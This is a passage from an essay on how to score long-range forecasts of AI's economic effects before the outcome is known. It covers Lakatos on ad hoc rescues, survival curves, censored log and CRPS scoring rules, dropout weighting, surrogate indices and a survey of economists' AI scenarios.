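The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper had been too quick to condemn rescues of this kind. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) observed that scientists rarely drop a good theory because of one awkward fact. They keep a "hard core" of central ideas and adjust a "protective belt" of side assumptions around it. He accepted such changes if they led to new predictions and some of those came true. Otherwise he called the research programme degenerating. His example was Marxism, whose followers had predicted that the working class would grow poorer. When living standards rose instead, they explained the rise with a theory of imperialism. Lakatos said such explanations were "cooked up after the event". *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation* likewise defends the search for Neptune as rational and argues that Popper's fear of ad hoc hypotheses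 was unfounded.

By Lakatos's standard, forecasters who blame slow adoption should say what else must be true if they are right. Surveys should show that few firms have reorganised around AI, and those that have should already be producing more. The same explanation would have passed this test for electrification. In 1901 few factories had switched to electric drive, but Crocker was already reporting large gains at those that had. If surveys instead showed that most firms had reorganised around AI and gained nothing, the explanation would have failed. A forecaster who then said that the statistics must be missing the gain, and named no other way to find it, would be defending the forecast without offering anything new to test.

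Lakatos set no time limit for a new programme to succeed, which he thought might take decades. He also thought that scientists could honestly stay with a degenerating programme if they kept its record public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* adds that he believed such programmes could sometimes recover. We can therefore use his standard to identify an empty excuse, but not to decide when to give up on a forecast. With survival probabilities, we can calculate how much each further quiet year counts against it.

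A long wait does not always count against a forecast. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to forecast that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and it did, sixteen years after his death. The decades without the comet did not count against his forecast, because he had not expected it sooner. If the comet had still not appeared by the 1760s, that would have counted heavily against the forecast.

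An effect can exist but be too small to detect. If the Earth moves around the Sun, as Copernicus argued in 1543, nearer stars should seem to shift against more distant ones over the year. Astronomers looked for this shift for nearly three centuries and did not detect it until 1838, when telescopes and measuring methods became good enough. Their earlier failure to find it was weak evidence against Copernicus, because early instruments could not have picked it up.

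People who score AI forecasts should also allow for noisy economic data. Suppose an effect that arrives within five years has only a 50% chance of showing up in the statistics by then. The probability of seeing no effect after five years rises from 0.42 to 0.71 under the Fast forecast and from 0.84 to 0.92 under the Slow forecast. Seeing no effect then favors Slow over Fast by 1.3 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

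### Turning "within ten years" into probabilities

Most public predictions don't include a survival probability. People say "within ten years" or "in five to ten years", and a judge has to decide what they meant.

Weather forecasters face the same problem with ranges. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) gives the example of a warning that flooding is "likely 6 to 9 hours from now", and treats it as a summary of a full probability distribution. One common summary is the interquartile interval, the range that holds the middle half of the probability. On that reading, "in five to ten years" puts 25% before year five, 50% inside the range and 25% after year ten. If the forecaster meant a range that was 80% likely to be right, only 10% lies after year ten, and if they meant 90%, only 5% does. If nothing has happened after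 ten years, the evidence would favor someone who had said "never" with certainty over this forecaster by 4 to 1 on the 50% reading, 10 to 1 on the 80% reading and 20 to 1 on the 90% reading.

Scoring a forecast with a deadline requires deciding how sure the forecaster was and how the probability was spread over the years. The table gives the probability of seeing no effect under four readings of "within ten years".

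| Reading of "within ten years" | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% by year ten, same chance every year | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 90% by year ten, same chance every year | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 90% spread evenly over the ten years, otherwise never | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90% by year ten, with a yearly chance that grows with the square of the time elapsed | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.0004 |

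At the year-ten deadline, only the forecaster's confidence matters, so the three 90% readings agree. Halfway to the deadline, the shape of the curve matters a great deal, and a judge who assumes the same chance every year will be too harsh on an effect that builds up slowly. Such effects are common among technologies that firms have to reorganise around, so the last row is often the most realistic reading before the deadline. After the deadline it is far too severe. By year 15 it makes the absence of any effect more than 2,000 times as probable under "never" as under the forecast, but that ratio comes from the judge's choice of curve, not from anything the forecaster said. A judge who has to invent a curve should therefore leave some probability for a late arrival.

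Falk and colleagues made the same point about shape with a second bus service, whose buses arrive at random instead of on a timetable, so a waiting passenger's hope of a bus falls more slowly. If buses come regularly every half hour, a passenger who has waited until midnight knows that none is running. If they instead have a one-in-six chance of arriving in each five-minute interval, the passenger should still think there is a 33% chance that the service is running.

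Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, will arrive show how much the starting assumptions matter. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated the chance of AGI from the fact that nobody had built it by 2020 and comparisons with other ambitious goals. According to Epoch AI, the method treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Davidson's central estimate was 8% by 2036, but other plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%.

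How much the years without success count against a forecast depends mostly on the chance of success it gave for the first year. The simplest version of the method extends a rule of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If the first-year chance was 1 in *k*, then after *n* failures the chance for the next year is 1 in (*k* + *n*). Counting one trial a year from 1956 gives 64 failures by 2020. A forecaster who started at 1 in 2 should have dropped to 1 in 66 by then, while one who started at 1 in 1,000 should have dropped only to 1 in 1,064.

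A judge rarely knows which curve a forecaster had in mind, so it makes sense to work out the odds under both a lenient and a harsh reading, and to call a forecast wrong only when both give strong evidence against it. For "within ten years" at the five-year mark, the readings in the table favour "never" by between 1.3 to 1 and 3.2 to 1, which is too weak to settle whether the forecast was wrong. The surest way to find out which curve a forecaster has in mind is to ask early on for their probability that nothing will have happened after five, ten and twenty years.

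## Which scoring rules still work while the outcome is open?

A judge who has a forecaster's probability for each year can start scoring before the outcome is settled. But scoring only the events that have already happened rewards dishonest forecasts, and so does marking every forecast that has not come true yet as a miss.

### Why the shortcuts fail

*Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), a paper on forecasts for small farmers, imagines a group whose model predicted the start of the last three large floods to within a day. An agency pays for the forecasts and prepares for a flood that never comes. It turns out that the model had predicted ten floods over the period in which those three occurred. The group had checked only the floods that occurred, so its record left out the false alarms.

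Lerch and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). They showed that any proper scoring rule stops being proper if it is applied only to cases with certain outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters assessed only after a disaster have an incentive to exaggerate the chance of one, because nobody checks their forecasts when no disaster happens. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites two recent studies that still scored weather models only on the extreme events that took place.

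Questions with a deadline create a similar problem. If a question about whether something will happen before 2036 has already been settled, the answer must be yes. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) checked for this problem in question sets used to test AI forecasters. At least 3.8% of the questions in one set, and at least 10% in another, had settled early in a way that revealed the answer. The researchers recommend using only questions whose answer a judge could have confirmed by now, whatever it was.

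Taggart and colleagues measured how much this kind of selection can distort a ranking. They simulated 10,000 products, each failing after three stages that last three months, two months and one month on average. Five invented forecasters gave a probability distribution for each failure date. The scores below are in months, and lower is better.

| Forecaster | What the forecaster knows | All 10,000 cases | Only cases settled by month 4 |
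|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | How long products last in general | 1.374 | 1.749 |
| Muli | How long the first stage took | 0.949 | 0.841 |
| Hannah | How long the first two stages took | 0.495 | 0.315 |
| Penny | The same as Hannah, but she thinks the last stage goes twice as fast as it does | 0.576 | 0.237 |
| Omar | The same as Hannah, but he thinks the last stage goes three times as slowly as it does | 1.001 | 1.127 |

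Hannah has the most information and uses it correctly, so a sound method should rank her first. About 21% of the products had failed by month 4, and Penny beats her if only those products are scored.

Suppose a product's first two stages took 3.5 months. The last stage takes a month on average, but the product is in the month-4 sample only if that stage took less than half a month. Among products that qualify, it took 0.23 months on average. Penny expects half a month and Hannah expects a month, so Penny's forecast is closer to the sample average even though Hannah's is correct. Similarly, if a judge scores only the effects of AI that have already arrived, most will be fast ones, and people who always expect things early will look best.

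Marking open forecasts as misses causes the opposite distortion. Slow, the forecaster from the last section with a median of 20 years, should say 50% for "within 20 years". If a judge settles that question after five years and counts "not yet" as "no", the chance of a yes is only 16%. Slow's expected Brier score is then 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.13 for saying 16%, so Slow does better by understating the forecast.

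### Two rules that work

The valid rules treat every date after the scoring date as a single outcome, "later". Here τ is the time between the forecast and the scoring date, and *t* is the time of the event.

The **censored log score** is:

- −ln *f*(*t*) if the event has happened, where *f*(*t*) is the forecast's *density* at *t*, or the probability per year that it gave to that moment
- −ln S(τ) if it has not, where S(τ) is the survival probability at the scoring date

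The **continuous ranked probability score** (CRPS), cut off at the scoring date, is:

∫₀^τ (𝟙{*s* ≥ *t*} − F(*s*))² d*s*

Here *s* runs over every moment from the forecast to the scoring date, and F(*s*) = 1 − S(*s*) is the forecast probability that the event has happened by *s*. 𝟙{*s* ≥ *t*} equals 1 from the moment the event happens and 0 before. The squared gap is therefore the Brier score for the question "has it happened by *s*?", and the integral adds up these scores over time, giving a result in units of time, such as years. If nothing has happened yet, the formula reduces to the integral of F(*s*)², so any probability the forecaster gave to an earlier arrival worsens the score.

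Both rules are *strictly locally proper* up to the scoring date. Forecasters get their best expected score only by giving their true probabilities for every date until then, and their probabilities for later dates don't affect the score.

Taggart and colleagues prove that a general method works, and their result is a special case of one by de Punder and colleagues. The judge replaces all dates after τ with "later", in both the forecast and the outcome, and then applies any strictly proper rule. This gives the forecaster an ordinary forecasting problem, because on the scoring date we know either when the event happened or that it belongs under "later".

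The judge has to make this replacement in every case, including those where the event has already happened. In 2020, Avati and colleagues proposed a score that cuts off the open cases but gives the settled ones a full CRPS. Forecasters then lose points in settled cases for probability they placed after the scoring date, and never gain from it in open ones. Their best strategy is to be honest up to the scoring date and then claim that the event is certain to come immediately afterwards. In the simulation, scored at month 2, this rule also put Penny ahead of Hannah, by 0.005 to 0.007.

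With the cut-off CRPS, Hannah came first at both month 6 and month 12, but Omar and Muli swapped places. Omar was ahead at month 6, with 0.380 to Muli's 0.440, and Muli was ahead at month 12, with 0.920 to Omar's 0.943. Omar knows when the first two stages ended, so he rightly rules out failures before then, but he expects the last stage to drag on. His probabilities are better than Muli's for dates up to about six and a half months, and worse beyond seven.

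The ranking of two flawed forecasts can therefore change with the scoring date. It can also depend on the scoring rule. Under the censored log score, for example, Omar beat Muli at both dates. Judges should announce both the date and the rule in advance.

The method can also work on real data in which most cases stay open. Taggart and colleagues compared two Australian Bureau of Meteorology systems for forecasting when rivers will flood. They had 665 sets of forecasts, each looking seven days ahead. In more than 81% of cases, the river did not reach even the minor flood level in that time. The systems' average cut-off CRPS scores still differed, at 3.29 and 3.74 hours, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.03).

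### Scores for Fast, Slow and Sceptic

The table shows the censored log scores of the three forecasters from the last section. Fast has a median of 4 years and Slow has a median of 20. Sceptic gives a 90% chance of "never" and otherwise agrees with Slow.

| What has happened | Fast | Slow | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event by year 5 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Event in year 5 | 2.62 | 3.54 | 5.84 |
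| Event in year 30 | 6.95 | 4.40 | 6.70 |

Under Fast, the chance of five years passing without the event is 42%. If that happens, Fast's log score is −ln 0.42 = 0.87. If the event instead comes five years in, the score uses Fast's density at that point, 0.073 per year, and is −ln 0.073 = 2.62.

The gaps between forecasters match the odds from Bayes' rule. With no event by year 5, Slow leads Fast by 0.69, which is ln 2, so the evidence favours Slow by 2 to 1, as before. Scores can be compared only within a row, because the scores for an event that has happened depend on the unit of time. Measuring in months would add 2.48 to each of them but leave the scores for "no event" unchanged. A fall from 2.62 to 0.87 between rows therefore does not mean Fast forecast better.

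Fast and Slow tie if the event comes at about 11.6 years. Fast scores better if it comes sooner, and Slow if it comes later. Sceptic trails Slow by 2.30 (ln 10) no matter when the event comes. Sceptic thought the event would probably never come, but still beats Fast if it takes more than 28 years, because Fast gave less than a 1% chance to a wait that long.

Even under a proper rule, the best forecaster can score worse than others on a single event through bad luck. If Slow's probabilities are exactly right, there is an 84% chance that nothing happens by year 5, and in that case Sceptic has the best score. Slow still has the best *expected* score at year 5, 0.69 against 0.93 for Sceptic and 1.07 for Fast, because Sceptic loses so much in the other 16% of cases. If the three had made the same forecasts about twenty unrelated effects, Slow would have an 85% chance of being ahead of Sceptic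 by year 5, but judges of long-range AI forecasts seldom have that many to score.

The cut-off CRPS ranks the three in the same order for the first two rows of the table. With no event by year 5, Fast scores 0.69 years, Slow 0.04 and Sceptic less than 0.001. If the event comes in year 5 and the judge scores the forecasts at year 10, they score 1.1, 3.0 and 4.8 years.

The log score and the CRPS differ most in how they score near misses. If a forecaster was certain that a boom would begin in exactly five years and it began after six, the log score would be infinite but the CRPS would be one year. The CRPS also needs no density, which helps when a forecaster has given only a few points on a curve.

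Surveys often ask for the probability of an event by several dates, such as 2030, 2040 and 2050. A judge can then use the probability given to each interval in place of a density. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) gives the log score in this form. The score is harder to apply when the scoring date falls inside an interval. If a forecaster gave 30% to 2030–2040 and the event has not happened by 2035, the judge has to guess how much of the 30% belonged to the years that have passed. Scoring in 2030 or 2040 avoids the guess, so survey designers should ask for probabilities at the dates when they intend to score them.

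### Medians, ranges and averages

Many forecasters give only a median date or a range, and judges can score these too. To score a median, the judge moves any forecast or outcome date later than the scoring date back to the scoring date, then takes half the gap between the two. If nothing has happened after ten years, the outcome counts as 10 years, so Fast's median of 4 years is six years off and scores 3. Slow's median of 20 years also becomes 10 and scores 0. For other percentiles, the judge multiplies the gap by a weight that depends on whether the event came before or after the forecast date. For a 90th percentile, the weight is 0.9 if the event came later and 0.1 if it came earlier.

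The score for a range charges for its width as well as for missing the outcome. For an interquartile interval, it is a quarter of the width plus the distance by which the outcome fell outside. Suppose one forecaster says "in five to ten years" and another says "in five to thirty", both meaning interquartile intervals. After twelve years with no event:

- The first has a width of 5 years and has missed by 2 years so far, so the score is 1.25 + 2 = 3.25.
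- The second has a range that now runs from 5 to 12, so the score is 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75.

An average date can't be scored in this way. Taggart and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reward honest averages when some outcomes are still open. Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance that an event comes after exactly two years. For the remaining 10%, one expects it after 12 years and the other after 62, so their average waiting times are 3 years and 8 years. Both averages fall before year 10, but a judge scoring the forecasts then could not tell them apart, whatever had happened. The judge could score their medians, which are both two years. The average is also useless for someone like Sceptic, because any chance of "never" makes the average wait infinite. Anyone asking experts when an effect will arrive should therefore ask for a median and a range, not an "expected date".

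### When follow-up ends at different times

People make forecasts on different days, so by the scoring date some may have had ten years to come true and others only one. This isn't a problem if the judge knows how long each forecast has been open, because the judge can score each one with its own cut-off.

A forecast about what happens within a fixed period is harder to score when some cases drop out of the study before the period ends. Suppose a forecaster says that 40% of firms will reorganise their work around AI within five years, and this is correct, with 20% reorganising in the first two years and another 20% in the next three. Researchers follow 100 firms, but half of them leave the survey after two years, for unrelated reasons. The researchers see 20 firms reorganise early, 10 reorganise later and 30 reach year five without reorganising. The other 40 left before their outcome was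 known. Among the 60 firms with a known result, half reorganised. Scored on those 60, a forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the 0.26 for the correct forecast of 40%.

The standard remedy is *inverse-probability weighting*. Each known result counts for more if similar cases were likely to have dropped out before anyone could see it. For a forecast *p* that an event will happen within a period *h*, with G(*t*) for the chance that follow-up lasts beyond time *t*, the weighted Brier score is:

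- (1 − *p*)² ÷ G(*t*) if the judge sees the event happen at time *t*, within the period
- *p*² ÷ G(*h*) if the judge follows the case to the end of the period and it does not happen
- 0 if follow-up ends earlier without the event

In the example, every firm was in the survey for the first two years, so the 20 that reorganised in that time count once. Only half remained afterwards, so the 10 that reorganised later and the 30 that never reorganised each count twice. The weighted totals are 40 firms that reorganised and 60 that did not, which is the true split. The 40% forecast now scores better, with 0.24 against 0.25.

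The method assumes that the firms that left were like those that stayed. If firms tended to leave because their AI projects had failed, the remaining firms would be unusually successful, and counting them twice would not correct for that. *Position: Stop Chasing the C-index when Evaluating Survival Analysis Models* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of dropout: dropout unrelated to the event, dropout explained by known traits such as a firm's size, and dropout that depends on something nobody recorded. The usual weights correct for the first kind, and weights calculated separately for each type of firm correct for the second. Researchers generally can't tell from the data alone which kind they have. Among 92 papers on predicting the timing of events, about 72% used measures that did not fit their stated aims, often without stating their assumptions about dropout.

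Large weights also make scores noisy. In *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022), Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues recommend at least 50 to 100 test cases. They suggest averaging weighted Brier scores over time only up to a point such as the 80th percentile of follow-up, because few cases remain after that. They also warn that the weighted Brier score can reward forecasters for overstating the chance of an event when some events never happen. But their calculation leaves out cases in which neither the event nor the end of follow-up ever comes, and counting those cases as still open on the scoring date removes the bias.

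Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) propose a newer method in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*. When the judge sees an event happen, nobody knows how much longer follow-up would have lasted. The method therefore averages the cut-off score over every length of follow-up that fits what the judge saw, weighted by how likely each length was. For the CRPS, each date *s* after an event at time *t* gets the weight G(*s*) ÷ G(*t*), the chance that follow-up would have reached *s* given that it reached *t*. The log score formula is the same as before. The same assumption about dropping out applies.

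The judge must estimate G without using the forecasts under test. Yanagisawa had earlier proposed scores whose weights depend on the true timing of events. Nobody knows that timing, so in practice the weights may come from the forecast itself. Jonkers and colleagues tested this in four simulated settings, each time ranking the true distribution against four wrong ones. Their own scores ranked the true distribution first every time. The log score with weights taken from each forecast ranked it second in three of the four settings, and the Brier version ranked it last in one. People who score AI forecasts should be just as wary of filling in open outcomes with the forecaster's own expectations, such as by giving credit for 60% of the open predictions because the forecaster expects that share to come true.

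### A platform score that rewarded early exaggeration

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found a related fault in the score that Good Judgment Open and several similar sites used. Forecasters could update their probability every day, and the site averaged their daily Brier scores over the days the question was open. If the event happened early, the question closed, and the average covered only the days until then.

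Their proof uses a question with a 10% chance of settling as yes after two weeks. Otherwise it settles as no after a year. A forecaster says *p* for the first two weeks and then, if nothing has happened, 0. If the event happens, those two weeks are the whole question and the score is (1 − *p*)². If it does not, they are only 2 weeks out of 52 and the score is (2 ÷ 52) × *p*². The expected score is:

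0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2 ÷ 52) × *p*²

This is lowest at *p* = 0.74. A forecaster who honestly says 10% has an expected score of 0.081, while one who says 74% has 0.026. The exaggeration grows as the early window shrinks. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and cannot happen later, the same formula gives a best answer of about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, but they seem to have entered 1% as 1.)

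They also looked for the effect in real forecasts. Good Judgment Open asked whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be Thailand's prime minister before 23 April 2021, and the crowd's early probabilities looked too high, broadly as the faulty score would encourage. This is only one question, and they did not think forecasters were inflating their probabilities on purpose.

The site could fix the score by dividing by the question's full planned length even if the question closes early. Two weeks would then count as 2 ÷ 52 whether or not the event happens, and the best answer would return to 10%. Metaculus already scored its questions this way, though new users were often surprised that questions that settled early were worth less. Good Judgment, the company behind the site, told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew about the problem and had raised it during the forecasting tournament run by IARPA,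 a US intelligence research agency, but other participants had voted against a change. The company's separate platform for superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments, used a proper rule.

Even a proper scoring rule works only if forecasters care about a score that may come years later. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster on a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. A yes would bring points soon, but a no could be scored only years later, when the forecaster probably "wouldn't care" about the score.

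### What the rules leave untested

None of these rules can test the part of a forecast that lies beyond the scoring date. Suppose two forecasters both agree with Slow for the first five years, but after that one keeps Slow's probabilities and the other thinks the effect will never come. At year 5 they get identical scores, and no other rule could tell them apart, because everything observed so far was equally likely under both forecasts. Jonkers and colleagues make the same point about medical studies, where any five-year risk is an extrapolation if researchers followed patients for only two years.

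A good early score can therefore depend on a small part of the forecast. Slow puts only 7% of its probability on the first two years. Judges can make this clear by publishing, next to each score, the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by the scoring date. At year 5, that probability is 58% for Fast, 16% for Slow and 1.6% for Sceptic. Sceptic's excellent score of 0.02 is therefore almost no evidence about whether the effect will ever arrive.

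## Can early indicators stand in for effects that have not arrived?

Proper scoring rules can use only what has happened by the scoring date. For an outcome in 2050, a judge may also want to predict the result from early measurements, such as how many workers use AI. Economists have a method for this that can work well when researchers have already followed many similar cases to the end, but nobody has yet done that for AI and productivity. The alternative is to split a long-range forecast into steps and score each one when its outcome is known.

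### The surrogate index

A *surrogate* is an early measurement that stands in for an outcome that we will know only later. Cancer researchers, for example, use the size of a tumour as a surrogate for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction. They need two sets of data. One is an experiment that is too recent to have late outcomes. The other is older data on people whose early measurements and late outcomes are both known, whether or not they had the treatment. The method has three steps:

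1. In the older data, estimate how the early measurements predict the late outcome.
2. Use that relation to predict a late outcome for each person in the experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average prediction for untreated people from the average for treated people. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older data, the chance of finishing high school rises by 0.5 percentage points with each extra maths point and by 1 percentage point with each extra reading point. The estimated effect on finishing high school is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

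Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, the experiment compared 4,405 people who were offered the programme with 1,040 who were not. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Without using that result, the researchers estimated the increase at 6.1 points, based on the first year and a half of data and the relation between early and late employment among 13,725 people in three other places.

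*Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that some technology companies use a simpler method, treating the early effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as the long-run effect. Without a conversion factor, that method would have put the Riverside effect at 11.7 points after a year and a half, which was too high because the programme's benefits later faded. But the surrogate index also needed enough data, and its estimate from only three months was 1.1 points.

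The researchers knew that a year and a half was enough only because they could check against the nine-year result. The task was also easier than most, because the nine-year average included the early months. They suggest building a "library" of surrogates that have matched known long-term results, which others could use to evaluate similar programmes.

### When the method is valid

The method depends on three conditions. The treatment must be assigned at random, or as good as random after adjusting for people's known characteristics. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measurements, a condition called *surrogacy*. And the relation between the early measurements and the late outcome must be the same in the new experiment as in the older data, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) observes that surrogacy and comparability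 both require this relation to stay the same, surrogacy across treated and untreated people and comparability across old and new data.

Athey and colleagues use online advertising to show how an early indicator, or surrogate, can mislead. If a company's past adverts were informative, people who clicked on them often went on to buy the product. If the company then tries clickbait, it will see more clicks and predict more sales, but the new clicks come from people with no interest in buying. Adding another surrogate, such as time spent on the website, reduces the error. An early measure can even rise while the late outcome falls, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change to an online service that makes users more active at first but later drives more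 of them away.

Judges can't use the two sets of data to test whether the conditions hold, because neither set contains both the treatment and the late outcome. They can still work out how much a failure of surrogacy would matter. If treated and untreated people with identical early measurements could differ by at most 3 points in the late outcome, and the other conditions hold, the estimate is off by at most 3 points. If a judge can't put any limit on that difference, and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the early data are consistent with a long-term effect of any size.

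### Hours saved as a surrogate for productivity

The spread of AI at work and the hours it saves look like natural surrogates for productivity. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that workers who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their work hours, which they said suggests a 1.1% rise in productivity across the whole workforce. They have continued the survey, and the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) puts the savings at 1.6% of all US work hours in early 2025 and 2.2% a year later. If workers turned every saved hour into extra output, that increase would have added about half a percentage point to productivity growth over the year.

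A surrogate index uses evidence from past cases to predict a long-term effect from early indicators. Suppose researchers had followed firms that bought office software in the 2010s and measured their output per hour five years later. It was 0.02% higher for each percentage point of staff who used the software and 0.5% higher for each 1% of hours saved. Then suppose an experiment gives AI tools to randomly chosen firms. Six months later, the share of staff using AI is 30 percentage points higher in those firms than in the others, and the tools have saved 2% of hours. The predicted gain in output per hour after five years is 30 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.6%.

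That prediction could go wrong in several ways:

- Workers may not use the time that AI saves to produce more. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) asked workers about both and found a correlation of 0.008 between time saved and change in output, which is practically none. If saved hours add nothing, the prediction falls to 0.6%. The study expects output gains to come as workers gain experience, so a relation estimated from today's workers may not hold in five years either.
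- AI may raise output in a way that neither surrogate measures. If firms that have the tools later reorganise around them and gain a further 3%, the true effect is 4.6%.
- The firms that bought office software may have been better managed to begin with. The older data would then credit the software with gains that came from good management, and the prediction would be too high. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a way to correct for hidden causes of this kind, which the standard method can't handle.

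The relation between an early indicator and a later effect can change even within a single technology, as it did with electrification. Suppose a judge in 1919 had credited all the growth in American factories' output per hour since 1899 to electric motors, and knew how far motors would spread in the 1920s. The judge would have predicted a gain of about 15% for the decade, but the actual gain was 72%. The early relation came from factories that had mostly kept their old layouts.

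Economists can compare the productivity of firms with and without AI tools, but they can't observe what US productivity would have been without AI.

### How well such predictions held up over 1 to 20 years

The best test so far comes from development economics, where some randomised trials have run for many years. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) used nine of them, including trials of cash grants in Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming pills in Kenya, with final results 5 to 20 years after treatment. For each trial, the researchers hid the late results, predicted them from earlier survey rounds, and compared the two. They estimated the relation between early and late outcomes from the trial's own untreated group, which favoured the method because the "older" data came from the same place and time as the new.

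Even so, the surrogate index's predictions were too low. The average effect in the trials was 10.5% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's outcomes vary. The predictions fell short by an average of 5 to 7% of a standard deviation, depending on the version of the method, so they were often little more than half the true effect. The shortfall was greater for larger effects. On average across the nine trials, a true effect of 30% of a standard deviation would have produced a prediction of about 9%.

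Bernard and colleagues suggest two reasons. The surveys probably missed some of the ways the treatments worked, and statistical predictions tend to pull everyone towards the average, which shrinks the gap between treated and untreated people. The estimates also had standard errors about half as large as those of the trials' own results, so a judge who looked only at the margin of error would trust them too much.

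An early measurement can predict the late outcome well and still be a poor surrogate. A firm's profits this year predict its profits in five years quite well, but they may be no use for estimating AI's effect on the firm. In these trials, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92 and was not clearly related to the size of the error. Complex treatments, such as training programmes with several parts, had an average error of 0.107 standard deviations, against 0.059 for simple ones such as cash grants. With only 16 treatments, that difference could be due to chance, but it is a bad sign for predicting the effects of AI, which reaches the economy in many ways at once.

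Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found no clear evidence that the error grows as the late outcome gets further away. It analysed eight of the nine trials, with predictions that reached 1 to 20 years ahead, and compared predictions of the same result made at different times. For example, researchers could predict the effect of deworming on income after ten years from either two or six years of data. After a correction for the general underestimate, the average squared error rose by 0.0009 for each extra year, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.0013 to 0.0031, which includes zero.

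If the squared error rises by 0.0009 a year, it would reach 0.018 after 20 years. Its square root, the typical error, would be 0.13 standard deviations, larger than the average effect in the trials. At the top of the confidence interval, the typical error would be 0.25. Only the deworming trial ran for more than 12 years, so the evidence on predictions beyond that point comes from a single treatment. Researchers also tend to follow up trials whose early effects were strong and seemed likely to last, and those are probably easier to predict.

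Judges should therefore not settle a forecast with a surrogate prediction. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that AI will raise productivity by 2%, but the surrogate index gives half the true effect, as it often did in the trials. The judge would record a gain of 1% and wrongly conclude that the forecast was double the real gain. A surrogate prediction can change how likely each forecaster seems to be right, but it is itself a forecast of uncertain accuracy.

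### Splitting a forecast into links

If forecasters also predicted the early measurements, judges can score those predictions directly. The survey by Karger and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to collect separate forecasts for the links between AI's abilities and the economy.

The researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of invited experts completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the economists' answers to compensate.

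Everyone gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or days.

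The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not firms use it. A capability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists assigned an average probability of 39% to the slow scenario, 47% to the moderate one and 14% to the rapid one.

Participants then forecast the economy both without conditions and under each scenario. Without conditions, the median forecast in every group was for US economic growth of about 2.5% a year to 2030, while government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0%. In the rapid scenario, the median forecasts of annual growth for 2050 were 3.5% among economists, 4.0% among superforecasters and 5.3% among AI experts. The economists also expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work by then, down from 62% today. By comparing this with the slow scenario, Karger and colleagues attributed roughly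 half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

### Where the economists disagree

The economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by pooling all the economists' probability distributions and dividing the variance, a measure of spread, into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Growth by 2030 | Growth by 2050 | Labour-force participation in 2050 |
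|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the economy in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about the economy in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement among economists about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects was more than 50 times as large as disagreement about AI progress, but both were small compared with the economists' own uncertainty. Learning that the rapid scenario had not happened would reduce the standard deviation for growth up to 2030 by only 9%, while learning that it had happened would increase it by 33%.

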